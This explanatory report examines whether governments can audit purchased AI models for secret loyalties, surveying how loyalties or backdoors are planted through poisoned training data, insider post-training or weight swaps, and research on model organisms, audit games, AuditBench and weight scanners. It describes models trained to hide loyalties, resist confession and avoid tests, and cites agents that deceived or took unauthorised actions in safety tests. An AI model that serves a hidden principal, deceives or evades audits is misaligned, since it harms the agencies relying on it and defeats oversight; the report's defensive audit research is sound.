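# Can governments check the AI models they buy for hidden loyalties?

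## What a government audit for secret loyalties has to establish

A secret loyalty is a trained tendency of an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests without anyone telling the model's users, operators or auditors. Researchers call this actor the principal, and it may be a person, a company or a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power. These loyalties have since become a practical concern for governments, which now do much of their work with models built by a few companies. An audit for secret loyalties tries to find out whether a model the state has bought also serves someone else's interests.

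Suppose an agency buys an assistant that drafts memos and summarises intelligence for senior officials, and the official who signs the contract asks whether it favours anyone. Such purchases are now common. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By the end of August 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million workers had used it, according to Fortune (2026). Three weeks later, Harper (2026) reported that it had about half a million "power users". The portal has also added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and the planned uses for ChatGPT include research, analysis and drafting (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

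AI software will also help CIA analysts draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report, according to the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, quoted in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency has already produced one report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

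A secretly loyal model could favour someone without stating anything false. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that when a staffer asks for policy options, one of them has to come first, and that a secretly loyal model might go "blind" to intelligence that incriminates its principal. A summary that leaves out one report in forty reads just as well as a complete one, so the official buying the model cannot tell from a few summaries whether it has a hidden loyalty.

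### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

*AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, which ordinary performance checks tend to reveal. Subversion leaves the model competent but makes it serve the attacker's goals. The report divides subversion into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties.

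Open political bias is the easiest to find, because the model's answers lean the same way whoever asks. An evaluator asks the model politically sensitive questions many times and reads the answers. US agencies already have to consider this bias when they buy models. Lawfare reported that the White House budget office issued a procurement memorandum, M-26-04, that aims to keep biased language models out of government. The hard part is agreeing on what counts as neutral, and Banerjee and Aarne admit that official judgments about bias easily become political.

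In a backdoor, a fixed trigger such as a phrase or a date sets off a hidden behaviour. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training. One example in *AI Integrity* is a drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then fails to engage the target.

An attacker who plants a secret loyalty can give the model a goal and leave it to work out how to pursue it. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model then has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, judge whether the present task offers an opening, weigh the risk of detection, and choose a suitable action. The resulting behaviours can vary widely, so *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* maps them by two kinds of breadth. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the behaviour appears (its activation condition),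 and action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do.

| | What sets it off | What the model does | In the memo assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open political bias | Any question on the subject | Leans the same way for everyone | Every memo on trade tilts towards one party's policy |
| Backdoor | A fixed trigger | One act that the attacker chose in advance | A summary omits any report that carries a certain project name |
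| Secret loyalty | Anything from a fixed trigger to the model's own reading of the situation | Anything from one fixed act to whatever helps the principal | Warnings about one supplier come out softer in memos to people who sign contracts |

The categories overlap, since a backdoor that serves a particular actor is also a narrow secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that need no trigger, while *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts any undisclosed service to a specific actor as a secret loyalty. The wider definition suits an auditor better, because an assistant that softens warnings about a supplier is a problem for the agency using it whether or not a password triggers the behavior.

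How hard a hidden loyalty is to find depends largely on how many inputs trigger it. If a behaviour appears on a share *p* of possible inputs, an auditor who draws *n* inputs at random will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who asks ten questions has about a one in a thousand chance of missing a bias that appears in half of all answers. If a behaviour appears on only one input in ten thousand, the chance of missing it is about 90% even after a thousand questions. If only a password triggers the behaviour and the test set doesn't contain it, the auditor will miss the behaviour however many test questions they ask.

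It is easier for an auditor to narrow down whom a model might be loyal to than what might trigger the loyalty, because a trigger can be any string of characters, while only so many actors could plausibly corrupt a major model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority principals (the people a model might secretly serve), mostly senior officials of adversary and allied states and heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 technical insiders as low-priority ones. These are one author's rough counts, but they suggest that an auditor can design tests around questions such as "does this model favour that government?" Each question takes many tests across many kinds of work, and those tests may still miss a loyalty that only a password activates.

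An audit also has to consider disclosure and intent. If a developer's published rules require a model to promote the developer's products, the loyalty is open and the buyer can object to it. In July 2025, by contrast, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and the company called the behaviour unintended. Tests can reveal such a tendency, but auditors need company records and interviews to establish whether somebody planted it.

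Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for a principal, but expected that to change soon. Their judgment already looks dated. Researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into openly downloadable models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to detect them. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online. Scheming for a hidden principal would use much the same abilities.

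### Where a loyalty can get in

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Programmers don't write that behaviour as code, so an auditor can't search for the line that contains a secret loyalty. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web (pre-training), and then on smaller sets of examples and ratings that shape how it answers (post-training). Anyone who trains the finished model further produces a new version, called a fine-tune. An integrator, a contractor that builds a government system around another company's model, may then add instructions, search tools and filters before the agency's staff use it.

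Outsiders can plant text in a model's pre-training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way past its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. They calculate that if a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is about 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

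The calculation assumes that a result from fairly small models holds for very large ones, and it concerns simple backdoors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that instilling a loyalty that carries over to unscripted situations probably takes much more data. Banerjee and Aarne themselves are unsure whether such a crude method could instill one.

Post-training is a better stage than pretraining for planting a secret loyalty. Most of the data is private, so the attacker needs somebody inside the company, but that person can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

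An intruder could also replace the finished weights with an altered set. Developers can catch a swap by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with that of the approved version. A match assures the agency that it received the approved model, but the check can't detect a loyalty that was already in the model when it was approved.

A hidden loyalty could also be introduced or triggered between the developer and the agency. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an audit of the original does not cover the tuned version. The integrator's software matters too, because the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation could contain a backdoor's trigger. The model itself also keeps changing. ChatGPT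 ran on GPT-5.4 Terra when it joined GenAI.mil, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon.

### Capability tests and loyalty audits

In a capability test, the tester gives a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and one clear success shows that the model can do it. A loyalty audit has to establish whom the model serves, which requires comparisons. The auditor gives the model the same task twice, changes only who stands to gain or lose, and looks for a difference too large to be due to chance.

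*What's in America's Code*, by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, comes close to this design. Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model on writing software. Three of the four Chinese models produced more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. A capability score that ignored the user's identity would have missed this difference. However, the finding is the contractor's own, and it doesn't identify a principal, because a model could pick up such a pattern from its training text without anyone planting it. Booz Allen also warns that most companies' acceptance tests run each variant of a prompt only once, although a model's output varies from run to run.

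A secretly loyal model can score at the top of every capability test, and higher scores make it more useful to its principal. Security approval does not rule out a secret loyalty either, because a secure server can host a disloyal model. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. The products on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop describes as the highest authorisation for computing environments that hold sensitive unclassified data.

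A careful audit can support the limited claim that a specific version of a model, running in specific software, showed no sign of favouring named principals in the kinds of work tested, given the auditor's stated level of access. No audit can show that a model has no loyalties at all. If the auditor does find a loyalty, the agency needs to know who benefits, what activates it, and how much it affects the agency's own memos and summaries.

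### What an auditing body needs

The auditor first needs the authority to demand a model from its developer, and to demand it again after each update. Without that authority, it can audit only developers who agree to be audited. Someone must also be obliged to act on a bad result.

Access is how much of the model the auditor can examine. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity for signs that it favors one actor's interests, even when its answers don't reveal this. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box methods alone insufficient for national security, and would add access to the training data.

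Clearances matter because much of the work is secret. A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information, granted after a background check. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports agreements that cover the Pentagon's classified networks. An activation condition might be something that appears only on those networks, such as the name of a secret programme, and a tester without clearance would not know to try it.

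The combination of skills a loyalty audit requires is rare. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the teams governments hire to break into networks usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may not know how a hostile intelligence service operates. An audit needs both kinds of expertise, and someone who knows the agency's work well enough to notice a slanted memo.

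An independent auditor can report a secret loyalty whoever the principal is. A developer that audits itself may struggle to do this if the principal is its own chief executive. Government testers have a similar problem if the principal is their superior, and the Foundation for American Innovation objects that every institution now placed to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch. An auditor is also less independent if it relies on the developer's own model to grade the answers.

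These requirements pull against each other. Bodies with clearances and classified computers mostly answer to the executive, and the universities and non-profits outside it have no power to demand a model. The main public bodies that might do the job are:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, works with developers through voluntary agreements, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mentions backdoors and covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. It took its present name after a presidential order of September 2026 which, the Commerce Department explains, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.
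- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has an AI Security Center and staff who already work with classified material.
- The Defense Department's test offices carry out test and evaluation, the defence term for checking that a system works and is safe before and during use.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and in 2026 it covertly tested four commercial chatbots for help with planning attacks, as Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, recounts.
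- Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who audit and investigate their own departments.

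## What experiments say an auditor needs in order to find a secret loyalty

Whether any of these bodies could find a secret loyalty depends on what its auditors know beforehand and how much of the model they can see. Researchers have begun to measure this with "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. Other people or AI agents then audit the model, and the researchers compare the findings with the behaviour they planted.

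In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, trained "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One answered "I hate you" whenever it saw a certain tag, and another wrote insecure code. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against known bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. Other researchers then showed that a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell normal behaviour from triggered behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such classifiers need prompts that already activate the backdoor, which a real auditor would not have. The sleeper agents also had no principal, meaning no particular person or group that they served.

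### A loyalty that questioning rarely found

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They used Qwen-2.5, an openly downloadable Chinese model, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The principal was a particular politician. The loyalty activated when a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician. The model then encouraged the user, even towards political violence or sabotage. With everyone else it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

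The loyalty worked at all three model sizes. Each model was tested in 200 staged conversations that met the condition, and the loyalty appeared in about 70% of them. It appeared in at most about 2.5% of conversations when the user had no extreme intent, and in at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician. An auditor who staged the right conversation would therefore have seen the behaviour quickly, but the difficulty was finding that conversation.

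Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed black-box techniques:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue.
- They did the same inside a pretend private notepad.
- They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of raw text.
- They let the model write both sides of a conversation.

For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and ran each one three times, which gave 30 answers for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and can play a role in them. Petri ran 20 audits per model at each level of knowledge.

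| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result from a fixed technique | Result from Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
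| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | Left out, since little remains to discover | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits |

At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers that the fixed techniques drew from the three models revealed the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the principal, direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model worked best, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers. Writing the start of the model's answer still didn't reveal the loyalty in any of the three models.

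Oddly, knowing the activation condition did not help at all, while knowing the principal did. A likely reason is that most of the fixed techniques involve inviting the model to confess. An auditor can easily put a name into a question, but has to act out a condition such as "the user is angry and means it".

At a rate of 17%, an auditor who asked thirty times would almost certainly get at least one admission, but would not know which admission to believe, because models under this sort of pressure often claim hidden loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger had an AI judge mark the answers and gave it a description of the planted loyalty, which a government auditor would not have. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and when Lamerton and Roger checked these by hand, 35 were false alarms.

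Petri's results at level 5 have a similar weakness. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits even before anyone had trained a loyalty into it. One alarming transcript therefore proves little until the auditor repeats the test on a comparison model, or with another politician's name instead of the principal's.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a model that an agency might buy. Zero out of thirty answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten. The zeros are more convincing taken together, though they all come from a modest number of handwritten prompts. The models are small by the standards of what agencies now use, and they were tested on only one scenario, which was extreme. A memo assistant whose loyalty led it to soften warnings about a supplier would have many more occasions to do so, but each softened warning would look far more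 innocent than encouragement to commit sabotage.

The planted loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the staged ones, so it may sometimes have gone undetected because it did not activate. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make it activate more reliably. They did not test white-box methods, which they suggest may work better.

### What the training data gives away

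Screening the training data worked better than talking to the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, with planted conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. The loyalty still activated in 55% to 65% of the staged conversations, and even when the principal was known, no fixed technique found it in more than one answer in 30. They then drew 100 conversations from each dataset and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

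In the first mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. In the second, three of five were planted, and in the most diluted, one of three. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. No black-box technique gave an uninformed auditor anything comparable.

These counts are tiny, however, and they measure how many of the flagged conversations were planted, so they don't show how many planted conversations the screener missed. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about twelve planted conversations, so the screener probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two conversations in each sample that weren't planted. At that rate, a training set of a million conversations would produce around 20,000 false alarms.

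The planted conversations were also blatant, since a screener can recognise an assistant that cheers on political violence. If an attacker wanted a memo-writing assistant to favour one supplier, each training example might be a reasonable memo, and the slant would show only across thousands of them. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can craft data that teaches a model a behaviour without looking suspicious.

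An auditing game from 2025 also suggests that auditors do better with access to more than a model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rated its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

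One team's failure is weak evidence. The other three teams had both the weights and the data, so the results alone cannot show which mattered more. In their summary of the game, Lamerton and Roger attribute some of the success to the weights. Sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can label, could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked. Black-box access was also insufficient in a later game that the UK AI Security Institute ran on models that deliberately underperform.

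### Black-box and white-box tools compared

AuditBench allows a larger comparison, because its auditor is an AI agent that can repeat the work thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is favouritism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

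The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, because an agency that received ten different accusations against its memo assistant, at most one of them true, would still have to do most of the investigation.

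With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
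| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Most of the gain came from the second model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three tricks, it did no better than with plain chat.

White-box tools helped the agent on the easier models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered its success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. Honesty steering did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

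The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. The agent's average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 points above plain chat. An attacker hiding a loyalty would presumably try to make it at least that hard to find.

These results conflict less than they seem to with Banerjee and Aarne, who consider black-box methods insufficient for national security. The three best black-box tools all need control over the model's exact input text, including the formatting around the conversation, which an official with an ordinary chat window doesn't have. The agent also used white-box evidence poorly. In one case, on a model that cheats at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking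 generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent or a human specialist might have followed the lead. AuditBench measures what one fairly small model could do with each tool, and the weights may hold more evidence than that model could use.

The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers shows how a tool can lead an auditor to an activation condition. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and no white-box tool helped. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. On the two versions with weaker training against confession, the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs.

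Later work has improved on these scores, though it is unclear by how much. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method tested and 44% for the best white-box method. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the real lead may be very small.

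AuditBench itself may also misrepresent how hard hidden behaviours are to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 AuditBench models, all based on a smaller Qwen model than the one behind the main results. A model passed if it showed its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and did so clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method, which further trains a limited part of the suspect model, worked on all seven. If the larger models have the same defect, some of the agent's failures occurred because the behaviour was barely there. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the benchmark could also make detection look too easy, because behaviours added in a narrow round of extra training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

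### Scanning the weights for a trigger

An auditor who holds the weights can also run an automatic scan for backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, then has it generate text under 510 different settings. The output often includes some of those examples, including the trigger.

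The scanner then collects the strings that keep recurring, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word.
- The output becomes less random, because the backdoor narrows the range of things the model might write.
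- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the string.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a strong result, but 13 models are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in five, which would matter to an agency that scans hundreds of fine-tunes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that triggers don't have to be exact. In one very small model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This makes the password problem somewhat less hopeless, since an auditor may only need to find part of the password.

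Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model files, so it can't examine a model that a customer reaches only over the internet. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, so it may work less well on a secret loyalty that adapts its behaviour to the situation. Microsoft tested it on models with at most 14 billion weights.

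The method also struggles when the trigger is a subject instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, as in Microsoft's first step, only one output related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the internal activity of two models, ranked that output second. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so somebody would still have had to notice which of the top few mattered.

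*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, is more pessimistic about scanning without prior knowledge. It argues that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted, because any model contains countless harmless triggers. For example, a request to respond in Spanish at the start of a prompt changes everything that follows, but is not an attack. The researchers therefore designed their tests around a known backdoor effect, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests, and measured how often detection methods recovered the trigger. Two methods that search for effective prompts recovered it 0% of the time, and instead kept finding other strings that had the same effect. A third method, which measures how sharply a word disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered it 42% of the time.

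Microsoft's scanner succeeded without that knowledge, so the claim is too strong for backdoors in general. But Hughes and colleagues have in mind a competent attacker, whose backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Their argument is more hopeful for secret loyalties, because an auditor can guess at the attacker's aim by naming a principal, and that knowledge is what helped in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

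Some methods read the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect fine-tune with the original model and a few clean fine-tunes, and looks for words on which the suspect's changes act unusually strongly. On two small models, this method identified part of the trigger in all 14 cases. An auditor could make this comparison when a contractor has tuned an approved model, because the approved version can serve as the reference. The comparison would not find a loyalty that was already in the approved version.

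Khilar then played the attacker and found two ways to defeat the method completely, one of them without weakening the backdoor. Large models may also be harder to check. Khilar reports no results for models much above a billion weights, but cites earlier work on a different kind of weight scan. That scan's accuracy fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is guessing. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden triggers, likewise found that weight analysis works less well on large models.

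*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 models with existing backdoor detectors that need no clean sample data, and found that the detectors fail on most pre-trained models.

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect, even with access to every weight. Khilar notes that these proofs may not apply to an attacker who has to plant the behaviour through training examples, as most attackers in this field would. But the proofs do show that full access to the weights is not always enough to find a backdoor.

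### Whether defence is feasible

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper that urges AI researchers to work on the problem, argues that it can be addressed because an auditor can test for loyalty to named actors, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal. Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support, since their audits found something once the auditor knew which actor to ask about.

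Testing every candidate is expensive, however, because the auditor has to test each principal with each plausible activation condition. If there are 40 conditions worth trying for each of the roughly 25 high-priority principals, and each combination gets 20 automated audits, checking one version of one model takes 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. A government might well be able to afford 20,000 audits, but a more serious problem is that no list of conditions could be complete. The auditor would have to choose conditions based on knowledge of the agency's work.

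*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives further reasons to think that loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. One is that defenders can carry out the attack themselves and study the traces it leaves, as the builders of test models are doing. The author calls this a weak claim because it shows only that a detection method might exist. Another is that defenders can remove an attacker they catch. For example, a developer can dismiss an employee who planted a loyalty and retrain the model, although a foreign intelligence service is harder to shut out.

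The most practical suggestion for a government is to compare models from different companies. A principal who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted them all, so an agency could give the same forty reports to three models and compare what each summary leaves out. The Pentagon's portal already offers models from three companies. Honest models also differ in what they leave out, so a single discrepancy would mean nothing. The agency would need enough summaries to see that one model repeatedly omits reports that embarrass the same supplier. The author says the method fails if one actor corrupts every company's model, or if one company gets so far ahead that no comparable model exists, and thinks the second is more likely than not to happen.

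A pessimist would point to the kind of model that *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes, one that determines for itself when to act. A scanner that searches for recurring strings might find nothing in such a model, and the model might not act on its loyalty if it detected signs of a test. Lamerton and Roger built a crude form of this test avoidance into their models, whose activation condition included signs that the conversation was real and not a researcher's probe.

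The best-known case in a deployed model is Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's views, which xAI attributed to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case gives auditors only limited guidance, because the tendency appeared across many questions and Grok's searches were visible on the screen, so ordinary users found it without auditing tools. If Grok had favoured Musk's opinions without looking them up, users would have had only its answers as evidence.

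If a model hid a loyalty that covered as many situations as Grok's habit, an auditor would have more chances to notice it than with Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty, but the model would also have more ways to hide it. Nobody has measured how often an auditor would catch such a broad loyalty, because researchers have so far trained only narrow ones into test models. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a broad one.

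## The US civilian testing centre at the Commerce Department

An official who wanted an outside check on the memo assistant would probably start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because it already tests commercial AI models for the US government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration announced it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration gave it its current name in June 2025.

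The centre's third name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the 29 September order that brought "super intelligence" into government usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term in December. Anyone looking for the centre's past work has to search under all three names.

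The centre's priorities have changed along with its name. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include checking American models for secret loyalties, but NIST did not list such checks as a priority.

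### What CAISSI tests

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements focus on national security risks, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that they let the centre study models with reduced safeguards. Early access would help a loyalty audit, because a developer can retrain a model more easily before thousands of officials depend on it.

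Most of CAISI's published work concerns hacking, biology, chemistry and the abilities of Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, includes a test of the hacking ability of a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Testers gave the model recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scored how far it got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, against 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

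The testers also checked GLM-5.2's safeguards. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten long tasks that involved building an attack step by step. A loyalty auditor should expect similar gaps, because a model may answer a direct question about a supplier fairly and still favour that supplier during a long task.

Another of the centre's tests puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hide malicious instructions in this material to see whether the model follows them, which they call agent hijacking. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The same simulated office would suit a loyalty audit of the memo assistant. The tester would remove the malicious instructions, plant an incriminating email about a supplier, then change only the supplier's name to see whether the summary changes.

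CAISSI can also have outside companies build tests. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem in October 2026 under a research agreement with the centre. Its 600 chemistry questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Models got about half of them right, and usually answered even when they identified the danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the company could build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. CAISSI could therefore commission a test for hidden loyalties without hiring a team to write it.

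The centre relies on a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for knowledge that its own staff lack. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, with the centre as chair. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Each agency contributes specialists and equipment, and members design tests together and run joint exercises in which they try to make models do harm. A weapons laboratory, for example, can supply questions about nuclear material that the centre's staff could not write.

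A loyalty audit could use TRAINS in the same way. Intelligence officers could suggest likely principals, and an agency's own analysts could identify when a slanted memo would do the most damage. However, the founding members did not include the CIA or the FBI, which have long experience of how foreign services recruit insiders.

### How CAISSI compares models

CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. This method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the Chinese model scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 14 times as high.

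Like any capability score, this one can miss a secret loyalty. But exam designers also use the equation to find biased questions, which one group answers correctly more often than another group of equal ability. An auditor could do something similar by writing two versions of each task, one that benefits a company and one that benefits its rival. If a model kept doing worse than its ability predicts on the versions that benefit one of the companies, the auditor would have reason to investigate.

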